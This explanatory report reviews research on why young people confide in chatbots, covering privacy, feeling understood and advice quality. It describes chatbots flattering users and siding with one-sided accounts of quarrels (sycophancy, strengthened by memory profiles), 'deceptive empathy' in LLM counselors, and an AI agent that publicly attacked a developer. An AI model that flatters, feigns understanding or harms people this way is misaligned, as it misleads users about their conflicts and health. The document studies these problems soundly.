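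Comparing chatbot users with nonusers could mislead in a similar way, because some people talk about their troubles more than others. Suppose a talkative student used to tell friends about ten of every twelve problems, but has told them about only seven since she started using ChatGPT. Her reserved classmate has never used a chatbot and tells friends about two. A survey would show that the chatbot user confides in friends far more than the nonuser, even though the chatbot has replaced three of her conversations with them.

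Surgo's figures suggest that people can have help available and still feel they can't use it. MacPhee and Sgaier report that 65% of those who used AI for their mental health did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. About two-thirds had used AI before, after or alongside professional support. If both figures describe the same 80 or so people, at least 30% or so of them had professional support at some point and also felt they had nobody to confide in. Some of them may not have found a professional until after they had used AI, but others were probably seeing someone they didn't trust, or didn't trust with this particular problem.

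The surveys are evidence against the idea that chatbots have completely replaced people for most young users. They give much less information about how many individual conversations have moved from friends to chatbots, which is the change most of the memo's participants described.

### What a diary study could show

A diary study could count those conversations. Every evening for several weeks, researchers would ask participants whether anything had upset them that day, whom or what they had told about it, and in what order. This would distinguish someone who tells a chatbot first and then calls a friend from someone who tells only the chatbot.

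It would also let researchers compare each person's behavior on different days. If the talkative student tells a friend about most of her bad days when she hasn't used a chatbot, but only half of them when she has, her talkativeness can't explain the difference, though other things could. She may use the chatbot mainly at four in the morning, when she wouldn't have called anyone, or save it for subjects she would never discuss with a friend. On her very worst days she may talk to everyone, which would make it look as if chatbots encouraged her to confide in people. The researchers could ask what she would have done without the chatbot, but people aren't always good at answering such questions.

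A better test would ask half of the participants, chosen at random, to stop using chatbots for personal matters for two weeks. If they then talked to people more than the other half did, chatbots had been replacing some of those conversations. If they just kept more to themselves, they had been telling chatbots things they would not otherwise have told anyone. Researchers would have to leave out anyone in serious distress, even though the answer matters most for those people.

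A diary study would need to recruit frequent users on purpose, and its results might not apply to less frequent users. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that only 5.8% of those in RAND's November survey who had asked chatbots for mental health advice did so daily or nearly every day. That is about 1% of all young people. Someone who asks once a month would contribute about one episode to a four-week diary, so a study of ordinary teenagers would collect very few episodes.

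A few weeks would also be too short to show whether young people gradually lose the habit of confiding in one another. In *What Don't We Know?*, the Rithm Project calls its survey a "snapshot" and asks what the lasting effect will be. Answering that would take repeated diaries from the same people over several years.

### Were they protecting their friendships?

Emily Weinstein told MindSite News that the participants weren't rejecting human connection, and that many were trying to protect it. This is a more hopeful reading of the phrase "instead of humans."

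The quotations mostly support her point about rejection. Apart from the young man who preferred chatbots to therapy, hardly anyone in the memo seems to want less contact with people. The participant who found ChatGPT more thorough than people still thought people were better at warmth and closeness, and several others would clearly have liked a friend who was awake or who took them seriously.

The quotations offer less evidence that many of them were protecting their relationships. In two of the 19 passages, participants give this reason more or less outright. The young adult with the heartbroken friend turned to a chatbot "out of respect for them," and a young woman didn't want to "trauma dump" on her friends. A third passage arguably counts too, in which the young woman asked ChatGPT whether she was in the wrong in a conflict so that she could reflect on her own part in it. Outside the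 quotations, Hopelab mentions participants who wanted a chatbot's help with an awkward talk at work or with writing to a friend in mourning, and they were plainly using AI to communicate with other people.

Most of the others were acting in their own interest rather than protecting someone else. Two participants were afraid that someone would use what they said against them. Others reasonably wanted a faster answer or better advice than their parents gave.

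The two motives are also hard to separate. One 24-year-old in the Rithm Project's study went back to AI after noticing that people were tired of hearing him complain about the same thing, and he didn't want to keep burdening them. Presumably he also wanted to avoid seeing that his friends were bored. Weinstein's team heard from all 30 participants and printed only a small part of what they said, so she may have better evidence for "many" than the memo includes.

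## Why does telling a chatbot feel safer than telling a friend or parent, and is it?

The young adult with the heartbroken friend tried talking to that friend first, and turned to a chatbot after the friend no longer wanted to listen. The young woman who went to AI because she didn't want to "trauma dump" on her friends doesn't mention anyone turning her away. She also thinks some things are best dealt with alone.

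Hopelab groups both accounts under not burdening others, but only the young adult knew that the friend had had enough. The young woman was guessing and could be wrong.

Teenagers in a separate study gave the same reason. *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* (Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 people aged 14 to 18 who had injured themselves in the past month. One turned to AI when they wanted to talk but couldn't "bother" anyone with "minutiae," and said you can rant to a bot "guilt free." Many of the 21 felt like a burden to others. The participants came to the study through a mental health screening website, so they were probably more troubled than most teenagers who talk to chatbots.

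### Do people overestimate the burden?

Experiments with adults suggest that people are too pessimistic about asking for help. *If you need help, just ask* (2008) found that people underestimated by as much as half how likely others were to agree to a direct request. In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley studied 2,118 American adults using imagined scenarios, memories and live encounters. Those who needed help underestimated how willing others were to give it and how good the helpers would feel afterwards, and overestimated the inconvenience. If this holds for teenagers and their troubles, the friends the young woman is sparing might have liked to help her.

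The people who could help misjudge the situation too. *Why Didn't You Just Ask?* describes four studies in which potential helpers underestimated how much embarrassment stops others from asking, which could lead them to overestimate how many would ask. One friend can easily keep quiet to avoid being a nuisance while the other assumes that anyone in trouble would have spoken up.

These experiments differ a lot from the situations in the memo, though. Many of the requests in the 2008 studies were for small favors from strangers, such as filling in a questionnaire or lending a phone. Listening to a friend describe the same quarrel for the tenth time is much more demanding. The 2008 studies also traced part of the error to how awkward it is to refuse, which people asking for help tend to overlook. A friend who agrees to listen because refusing is awkward may still find the conversation a burden.

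Confiding in friends or relatives sometimes does burden them, and their reaction can make things harder for the person who confided. *Seeking help for depression from family and friends* quotes someone whose relatives and friends "felt overwhelmed and inadequate," which added to the pressure on that person. Another respondent complained of listeners who became part of the "drama," expected regular updates and found it hard to back off. People who confide in a chatbot at least don't have to take a call from it the next day asking how they are.

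### What talking about problems does to a friendship

Hopelab suggests that young people may lose something when they avoid burdening friends with their problems. It cites *More benefits than costs* (Bernasco and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that talking through problems can strengthen a friendship and does more good than harm. The paper is about co-rumination, or excessive talk about problems between two people. Its 510 Dutch participants, in two groups with average ages of about 12 and 18, answered questions four times about their closest friendship and their own symptoms of depression.

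Adolescents who co-ruminated more than others had better friendships but also more symptoms of depression. Unhappy people have more problems to talk about, so the researchers also compared each adolescent with themselves at other times. When adolescents co-ruminated more than usual, their friendships were better than usual and their symptoms were no worse.

But more problem talk at one time did not predict a better friendship later, so the memo's claim that such talk "can strengthen friendship" goes further than the study. Friends may open up more while they are getting on well. The study is better evidence against the fear that a lot of problem talk makes teenagers depressed, since the talk did not predict a later rise in symptoms either. The study can't show whether the listener gets worn out, because co-rumination describes the talk between two friends, not which friend is supporting the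 other.

Hopelab also cites Costello and colleagues (2024) for the broader idea that asking for help, sharing struggles and making up after being hurt can strengthen relationships. Even if that's true, it doesn't justify pressing a friend who has just asked for a break. The young adult in the memo respected that limit, which may have helped the friendship.

### Judgment and betrayal

The memo's next reason combines the fear of being judged with the fear of what a listener might do later. A Black teen girl asked a chatbot questions about her body because it was "just me and a chatbot," with nobody to look down on her. Two young adults were more worried about what might happen later. A Black woman who described herself as not very trusting felt comfortable telling AI "literally anything" because it isn't a person who could use her business against her. A white nonbinary person with what they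 called severe trust issues said, "You can just delete a ChatGPT log, or it's just exclusive to you."

People tend to be franker when they believe no person is listening. In a 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California, adults talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and showed their sadness more openly. One teenager whom Ramirez and colleagues interviewed said of AI, "It's almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human."

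The fear of judgment is probably exaggerated too, at least on average. *Let It Go*, by Kardas, Kumar and Epley, describes twelve experiments on revealing something bad about oneself. Kumar summed them up in Scientific American by saying that people likely expect harsher judgment than they would receive.

An average result is little comfort to someone whose family really would react badly. In the Brookings podcast *How should we approach chatbots’ mental health and privacy concerns?* (Stewart, Saubestre and Gardner, 2026), Shae Gardner of LGBT Tech recalled searching online at 15 for whether it was okay to be gay. She said a search engine had seemed safer than a person because of the discrimination around her, and that today she would probably ask a chatbot. The memo's researchers deliberately recruited many LGBTQ+ participants, some of whom may have had similar reasons to be careful. The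 experiments are also about how harshly a listener judges, not whether the listener gossips.

### How much does the fear of judgment matter?

In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (April 2026), Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues tried to separate the fear of judgment from more practical obstacles to therapy. They surveyed users of Ash, a chatbot designed for emotional support, and analyzed answers from the 395 people who had written about their experience of therapy or their reasons for never having had it. Two readers noted whether each answer mentioned shame or stigma, trouble accessing a therapist, or cost.

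| Obstacle to therapy | Share who mentioned it | Difference in Ash's rating (1–5 scale) | Difference in sessions with Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame or stigma | 18.8% | +0.45 | −20% (could be chance) |
| Access | 17.5% | +0.31 | +64% |
| Cost | 24.3% | +0.13 (could be chance) | +70% |

People who mentioned shame rated Ash more highly but didn't use it more often, while people who couldn't get to a therapist or afford one used it much more. The result for number of sessions is firmer than the result for ratings. Shame and cost differ by 0.32 points in the ratings, with a rough 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.67, and shame explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

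The link between shame and higher ratings appeared only among people who had been in therapy. Stamatis and colleagues suggest that some people still feel judged after they start seeing a therapist. The different questions each group was asked may also explain the result. The researchers asked people who had never had therapy why they hadn't, but invited those who had to share any other thoughts about it. Someone who brings up shame unprompted probably feels it more strongly than someone who gives it as one reason for avoiding therapy.

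The main problem for the memo's purposes is that only 23 of the 395 participants were aged 18 to 24, and none were younger. The study also compared a chatbot with therapists, not with friends or parents. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

A French survey is closer to the memo's question. The polling company Ipsos bva asked 1,000 people aged 11 to 25 in France how easy they found it to talk about their problems with various people and with AI tools (*L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens*, 2026). 68% found it easy with friends, 61% with parents and 51% with AI. On a standard anxiety questionnaire in the same survey, 28% scored high enough to suggest generalized anxiety disorder.

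| Easy to talk to about problems | Ages 11–12 | Ages 21–22 | Lower anxiety scores | High anxiety scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 81% | 51% | 74% | 55% |
| Parents | 85% | 38% | 71% | 36% |
| AI tools | 49% | 51% | 49% | 58% |

In the anxious group, the share who found AI easy to talk to was slightly higher than the share for friends and far higher than the share for parents. This is mostly because they found people harder to talk to. Compared with the less anxious group, the share was nine points higher for AI, but 19 points lower for friends and 35 points lower for parents. Age has a similar effect. About half of every age group found AI easy to talk to, but the share for parents fell from 85% at ages 11 and 12 to 38% at 21 and 22. Since the anxious respondents were also older on average, age explains some of the difference between the two anxiety groups.

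Of the 475 who had used AI for personal matters, 36% did so to feel heard without judgment and 35% to talk about things they told nobody. Half of the daily users gave the absence of judgment as a reason, compared with a quarter of the occasional users. This seems to conflict with the Ash study, where shame was not associated with more use. The French respondents are much closer in age to the memo's participants, so their answers deserve more weight here. However, daily users may have come to appreciate a chatbot's lack of judgment through using it. Sparing other people was not among the ten reasons in the results, so the survey can't show how common that motive is.

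If the 35% really tell nobody about these things, the chatbot hasn't replaced conversations with a friend. Some respondents to a 2026 survey behind Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* described something similar. One takes worries about relationships, family and the future to AI because it feels easier to ask "without feeling judged."

### What happens to the conversation

A chatbot won't repeat a conversation to classmates, but the conversation may not be "exclusive to you," because the company stores it. Deleting a chat from one's history doesn't always erase it from the company's servers.

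In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as possible evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Google's rules at the time let it keep Gemini chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even after users deleted them. By late 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all use consumers' chats to train their models, depending on the user's settings.

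OpenAI also announced in August 2025 that human reviewers look at conversations in which someone appears to be planning to hurt other people, and that it may contact the police if they see an imminent threat. A month later, it introduced parental controls. If a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the company can alert the parent when it detects signs that the teenager is in acute distress. Companies often revise such rules, so the current versions may differ.

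The alerts may well save lives, but they also remove one of the reasons for confiding in a chatbot. Some teenagers Ramirez and colleagues interviewed didn't mention self-injury in therapy because they thought the therapist would have to tell their parents. Of the nine who were seeing a therapist at the time, three had not mentioned it. If a teenager confides in ChatGPT to avoid this, a parent could still find out.

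The memo raises the privacy problem but supports it with a poor example. Hopelab warns that chatbot behavior is unpredictable and "in one case, resulted in destructive behavior, including blackmail and slander." In the linked article, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) publicly criticized a software developer who had rejected its code. Nobody had confided in the agent. The memo's other points, that companies can suffer data breaches and have their own reasons for wanting the data, are much more relevant to a teenager with a secret.

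Whether a chatbot is safer depends on whom the user is afraid of. It is safer for someone who worries about a friend turning on them, because the company that runs it has little interest in one teenager's quarrels and doesn't know the people involved. But a chat log is a word-for-word record, which is harder to deny than a friend's vague memory, and a hacker, a court or a parent holding an unlocked phone might read it.

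Many young people don't know what happens to the information they give AI. In the Ipsos bva survey, only 32% said they knew, although 56% trusted AI at least partly to keep a secret. The share who said they knew was 44% among those who use AI for personal matters, which implies about 21% among the rest. More may know about particular risks, since 71% of children in another survey knew that companies may use chats for training.

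Knowing the risk doesn't necessarily stop people from confiding in chatbots. One Asian teen girl told Figueroa and her collaborators, "I'm always scared that this information could get out," and noted that she was giving it to a company in writing. A young Hispanic man worried that AI companies might cooperate with people who don't share his values. Both were aware of the risks, and the memo's participant who trusted the delete button may not be typical.

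### Why users keep it secret

Most young people who confide in chatbots don't tell anyone about it. Figueroa and colleagues found that most of their 48 participants hid it from parents, peers and teachers, though a few talked about it freely, and concluded that the subject is still taboo. In RAND's national survey, 63% of those who had asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody.

Embarrassment is clearly part of it. The teenagers in the self-injury study tended to apologize before describing talking to AI. One began with "I'll admit it," and another with "This is really dumb, but I don't care, I guess." Pew found that most parents disapprove, which gives teenagers another reason to keep quiet.

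The secrecy may often have more to do with the problem than with AI. A girl who asks ChatGPT about her body so that nobody will know can't mention the conversation without risking being asked what it was about. If that is the main reason, the secrecy will continue even after talking to chatbots becomes ordinary. In other cases there may be no secret. RAND asked only whether people had told anyone, and someone who once got a breathing exercise from a chatbot before an exam may never have thought it worth mentioning.

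One young Black woman who spoke to Figueroa and her collaborators suspected that hiding things can also become a habit. She thought she might be more comfortable speaking up about her feelings if she didn't have AI and couldn't "hide behind a robot."

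## Do chatbots understand their users, and will they say when a user is wrong?

The young man who preferred chatbots to therapy felt that ChatGPT understood him better. He said a therapist may be empathetic without having been through the same situation, but ChatGPT replied "as if it went through the exact same thing." He added that it "knows what you want to hear."

He meant this as praise, but the Black teen girl who complained that AI agrees with its users used almost the same words. She thought it picked up the user's tone and pandered to it. They may well be describing the same behavior, though Hopelab puts his remark under the memo's third reason, feeling understood, and hers under the fifth, a neutral view.

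Two other participants wanted nearly opposite things from a chatbot. The Black woman who talked about microaggressions with ChatGPT instead of her white best friend wanted a listener who knew what they were like. The woman who asked a chatbot whether she was in the wrong wanted an opinion free of her friends' bias in her favor, and she trusted it partly because it didn't "know too much about the other person or me."

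### How a chatbot comes to sound as if it had been there

ChatGPT has never experienced a racial slight, but it learned from the writing of many people who have. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of training, in which a language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. That text very likely includes many accounts of microaggressions, along with replies from people who recognized the experience. When a user describes a similar incident, the most probable continuation resembles one of those replies.

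Developers then train the model on example messages paired with good answers, so that it responds to a message instead of continuing it. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Both stages can favor a warm reply that begins by acknowledging the user's feelings.

Memory adds to the impression that a chatbot understands its user. Many chatbots store notes about the user or look up earlier conversations, and the software gives the model this material along with the new message. If the woman had mentioned her job and her best friend a month earlier, the reply could refer to both, as a friend's would.

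Whether this amounts to understanding depends on what the word means. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* distinguishes understanding from sharing an emotion, feeling compassion, validating someone and helping them feel heard. A chatbot can often explain accurately why a remark was humiliating, which may be more than the white friend could have done. But it has no experience of its own to report, while a Black friend could have told her about objecting to such a remark and what happened next.

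### People feel heard, but less so when they know it is AI

*AI can help people feel heard*, an experimental study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, found that messages written by AI made recipients feel more heard than messages written by people. But recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI, according to USC Marshall, the business school where the three worked.

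*The AI Empathy Paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, describes a similar result from four studies led by Joshua Wenger. Given a choice between an empathetic reply from a person and one from ChatGPT, participants chose the person 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and validating.

Everyone interviewed for the memo knew they were talking to a chatbot, and some felt understood anyway. This is consistent with the experiments, because the interviewees were users, and people put off by the chatbot label probably wouldn't become regular users. The experiments also provide little evidence about friends. Even a clumsy message can mean a lot from someone who has known you for years.

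Researchers at Brown University think this impression is partly deceptive. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues studied versions of GPT, Claude and Llama instructed to act as therapists. Seven trained peer counselors talked about themselves to the chatbots, and three licensed psychologists reviewed simulated chats. *AI Counselors Cross Ethical Lines* reports a total of 137 sessions over 18 months.

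Brown University's *New study* (2025) reports 15 ethical risks. One group is "deceptive empathy," which includes phrases such as "I see you" and "I understand." The chatbots also sometimes reinforced users' negative beliefs about themselves or others. For example, agreeing with a boy who writes that nobody likes him would be the wrong reply, even though it wouldn't flatter him.

The Brown study shows that these things happen, but not how often they happen to teenagers in ordinary ChatGPT use. Hopelab also slightly overstates the study's findings by citing it as evidence of a false sense of "shared experience." Saying "I understand" claims less than saying "I've been through this," and people also say it when they don't quite understand.

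### A chatbot that talks like a friend

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested how much a chatbot's wording matters to adolescents. They showed two invented chats to 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each. Both chats were about a student whose ideas for a group project were ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot writes like a friend, with phrases such as "I care" and "I've got your back." In the other, it is supportive but points out that AI doesn't experience feelings, and talks about students in general.

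| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents, for their child |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-like | 67% | 53% |
| Openly artificial | 14% | 29% |
| Both equally | 19% | 18% |

These percentages leave out the 31 adolescents and 19 parents who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure. Parents were more cautious than their children, but most still chose the friend-like version.

On five-point scales, the adolescents rated the friend-like chatbot as more human (4.03 against 3.30) and felt emotionally closer to it (3.62 against 2.83). They may well have found it more helpful too. The 0.41-point difference in helpfulness wasn't statistically significant, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the two chatbots seemed similarly helpful, but it was larger than the 0.31-point difference in trust, which was significant.

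The researchers also report that the friend-like style appeals especially to vulnerable adolescents. Those who preferred it had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the openly artificial style. On the anxiety scale, where young people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, those who preferred the friend-like chatbot scored 51.3, which is close to average. The 35 or so who preferred the other scored 44.9, so they were less anxious than average. This supports the idea that calm adolescents can do without the warmth more strongly than it supports the idea that troubled ones are drawn to it.

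Kim and colleagues meant the chats to differ only in style, but the chats also differ in content. The openly artificial chatbot suggests that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally, while the friend-like one never mentions what the classmates might have been thinking. Some adolescents may have preferred the friend-like chatbot because it took the student's side.

### Why chatbots agree so much

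In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The usual explanation is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings rewards agreement. Recent evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three large collections of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable of two answers somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But in one collection, made up of votes by users of a public website, the gap was 23.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, such as a quarrel. In the other two collections,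 the gap in such cases was close to zero.

Yang and colleagues studied when sycophancy appears during training, using three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes validating the user and softening criticism, the models scored 41% to 53% after learning from general text and 75% to 84% after learning from example answers. Training on preferences then changed the scores by at most four points. Most of the increase seems to have come from the example answers, at least in these models. Companies don't release the intermediate versions of ChatGPT or Gemini, so outside researchers can't repeat the test on them.

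A company can also produce sycophancy by asking for something that sounds harmless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading criteria for "supportiveness." The criteria rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views and penalized answers that challenged the user. A small model trained on these criteria agreed inappropriately about six percentage points more often than one trained on the opposite criteria. The average gap for 20 values like supportiveness was about three points, and the researchers had picked values likely to show the effect.

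Their third experiment bears directly on the woman who thought ChatGPT knew little about her. They gave 14 models a message that called for some disagreement, either alone or after a short profile of the invented user who sent it. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The memory that helps a chatbot seem understanding can therefore also make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't, and a user who wants a neutral opinion would do better to turn memory off.

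The same experiment supports the teen girl's remark about tone. When given no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% of messages whose writers seemed open to it.

### Hearing only one side of a quarrel

Even a chatbot with no tendency to flatter would have trouble judging a quarrel from one person's account. Suppose users are at fault in half of their quarrels, and 60% of those at fault leave out the detail that would show it, perhaps without noticing. Out of 100 accounts, 50 would come from users who did nothing wrong, and 30 from users who were at fault but left out that detail. A chatbot that reasoned perfectly from the facts it was given would clear all 80 users, 30 of them wrongly.

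A friend also hears a one-sided account, but may know the other person or have been in the room. The woman in the memo saw an advantage in ChatGPT knowing neither party. ChatGPT doesn't have a friend's loyalty, but it also has no way to check her story. A careful chatbot would ask what the other person would say, or admit that it can't tell.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 chats in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of the chats overall and in 25% of those about relationships. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

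People also pushed back on Claude more often about relationships, in 21% of those chats compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of chats where the user pushed back and 9% where they didn't. Some of the users who pushed back may have been right, but a user can evidently talk Claude out of a fair judgment.

### What agreeable advice does to people

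The memo cites the best-known study of the consequences of sycophancy, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* first compared human judgments with those of 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and open models from companies such as Meta and Mistral. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of the chosen posts, but on average the models approved of what the writer had done in 51% of cases.

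The Decoder reports a case in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, is easy to misread. It appears to be the average of three results: 48 percentage points above the human rate on general advice questions, the 51% on Reddit posts, and 47% on statements about harmful or dishonest actions. The researchers chose Reddit posts with a human rate of zero, and they give no human rate for the harmful actions. The people voting on Reddit were also strangers. Friends might well have sided with the writers more often than the models did, and the woman in the memo wanted to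 avoid her friends' bias.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict posted on Reddit, where readers had blamed the person who posted it, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair things. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who got approval and those who got disapproval.

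| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where participants' willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10% (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.75 points). When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, three quarters of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received approval.

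Participants trusted replies labeled as coming from AI less, but those replies influenced their view of the conflict just as much. Those who considered the adviser more objective were swayed more, and many described the sycophantic chatbots as "fair" or "honest." This is a concern for people who consult ChatGPT because it seems neutral. The sycophantic replies may have swayed participants because they mentioned the other person less.

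The experiments didn't include a group that got a neutral reply or no reply, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Another limit is that in the real conflicts, some participants presumably had nothing to apologize for.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group that got no advice. Its 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning before making choices such as how to invest or share money. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet talking to it moved people away from that leaning on average. Even one-sided advice can contain a consideration the user had missed. However, dividing money in an experiment is very different from quarrelling with a friend, and Cheng and colleagues' results are more relevant to such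 quarrels.

The two studies' results also seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants were 13% more willing to return to the approving chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the normal one. Both results can be true if people prefer approval to criticism but get tired of heavy flattery.

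Cheng and colleagues' participants were 38 years old on average, so the results may not hold for teenagers. A 15-year-old has had less practice at judging quarrels and might be easier to convince. But the teen girl in the memo already expected pandering, which is a more specific warning than a label saying a reply came from AI. Settling this would require an experiment with teenagers.

### Has sycophancy fallen?

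Newer models are not generally less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend by release date. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0, which is not reliably different from the 2.0 score.

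Some models have improved. Anthropic used what it had learned from its relationship chats to train Claude Opus 4.7, and reports half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The company ran the test itself, with another Claude model as the grader. It also used conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user, which may favor a newer model over those versions. Still, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that low rates are possible. Without a profile, the 14 models they tested agreed inappropriately in 0.2% to 48% of cases, so it matters a great deal which chatbot a teenager uses.

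The most useful recent test of the memo's fifth reason is *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026). In spring 2026, Klem and Peters gave four chatbots 1,000 quarrels from Reddit, each told once by the person readers had cleared and once from the side of the person at fault. The chatbots had to say whether the narrator was in the wrong, and a chatbot that cleared both narrators of the same quarrel was siding with whoever was talking.

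Klem and Peters ran the test both in the public apps and through the direct connection that companies offer software developers. Most sycophancy research uses the developer connection.

| Chatbot | Cleared both sides, app | Cleared both sides, developer connection |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |

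For three of the four chatbots, the app was about twice as likely to clear both sides of blame, while DeepSeek's app was less likely to. Much of the published research may therefore understate how often ordinary users get such replies. The companies may add instructions to their apps that make the replies warmer, though Klem and Peters couldn't confirm this.

The test made the chatbots give only a verdict, though in ordinary use they could have said that both people had a point. It also can't distinguish flattery from being misled by a one-sided story. Both failures have the same effect on someone asking whether she was in the wrong. She could check for both by opening a new chat with memory turned off and describing the quarrel as the other person would. If ChatGPT then sides with the other person, its first verdict was weak evidence of who was right.

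## How good is the advice, especially for someone in distress?

For the boy with the big soccer game, the problem was that his team's best player was injured. His father kept telling him to focus on the game, which didn't help. A chatbot gave him steps for calming down, and he said they worked. A Black teen girl had a similar complaint about her parents, who would tell her to go outside or give her "something like a quick Band-Aid." She wanted to go into her problems in depth, and thought ChatGPT did that.

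Hopelab gives both as examples of the memo's sixth reason, concrete advice. A Black young adult woman went further and called ChatGPT's advice "fantastic" compared with what humans offer. She said it can suggest coping mechanisms that people don't know, but that it can't give affection. The young adult who was estranged from their family said only that a chatbot helps "if you have nothing else."

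All four compared the advice with what they could get elsewhere, which was sometimes very little. That is a sensible way to decide whom to ask, but advice can be better than a father's "just focus" without being good.

### Most users call it helpful

In the November survey by McBain and colleagues at RAND, 91.7% of young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice found it helpful. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of only 55.9% from English schools.

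| Survey | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues (US) | 25.0% very helpful, 66.7% somewhat helpful | Not offered | 8.3% not helpful |
| Okechukwu and colleagues (England) | 55.9% helpful | 31.4% neither | 12.8% unhelpful |

Much of the gap probably comes from the answer choices. An American teenager with no strong opinion had to choose between "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful," and most people in that position would choose "somewhat helpful" to be polite. The shares who answered negatively are much closer, and the remaining difference could be due to chance because the RAND survey included only about 180 users.

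Differences between groups are even less reliable. In RAND's spring survey, Black users were much less likely than White users to find the advice helpful, according to HealthDay's *13 Percent of U.S. Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI*. In November, all 16 Black users seem to have found it helpful.

The third survey, by Surgo Health, is harder to interpret. Hopelab cites the survey's finding that over two-thirds of users described AI as helpful for mental health concerns. But MacPhee and Sgaier write that half felt neutral or negative about the support and one in three wished they hadn't used AI for this. If all these figures describe the same users, at least one in six called AI helpful but felt neutral or negative about it.

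That is quite possible. One participant felt "a little better" afterwards but compared it to "putting a band-aid on a giant gash," which is similar to what the teen girl in the memo said about her parents. The Jed Foundation reports that short-term relief was common but didn't consistently lead to good experiences over time. The survey included only about 80 such users, so each of these percentages could easily be off by ten points.

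### Why a satisfied user may have had bad advice

RAND warns that its 92% figure may reflect sycophancy rather than the quality of the guidance. Timing can also make advice seem more helpful than it was, because people tend to ask for help when they feel worst and usually feel better later anyway. Someone who does a breathing exercise at midnight and feels better in the morning will credit the exercise even if it did nothing.

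Users also can't easily tell what the advice leaves out. A doctor might ask a tired, hopeless student about sleep, medication or thoughts of suicide. If ChatGPT only suggests a better study schedule, the student may be happy with that. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) add that a young person who feels helped may put off going to a parent or a professional while their symptoms get worse. No study has yet followed young users to find out how often this happens.

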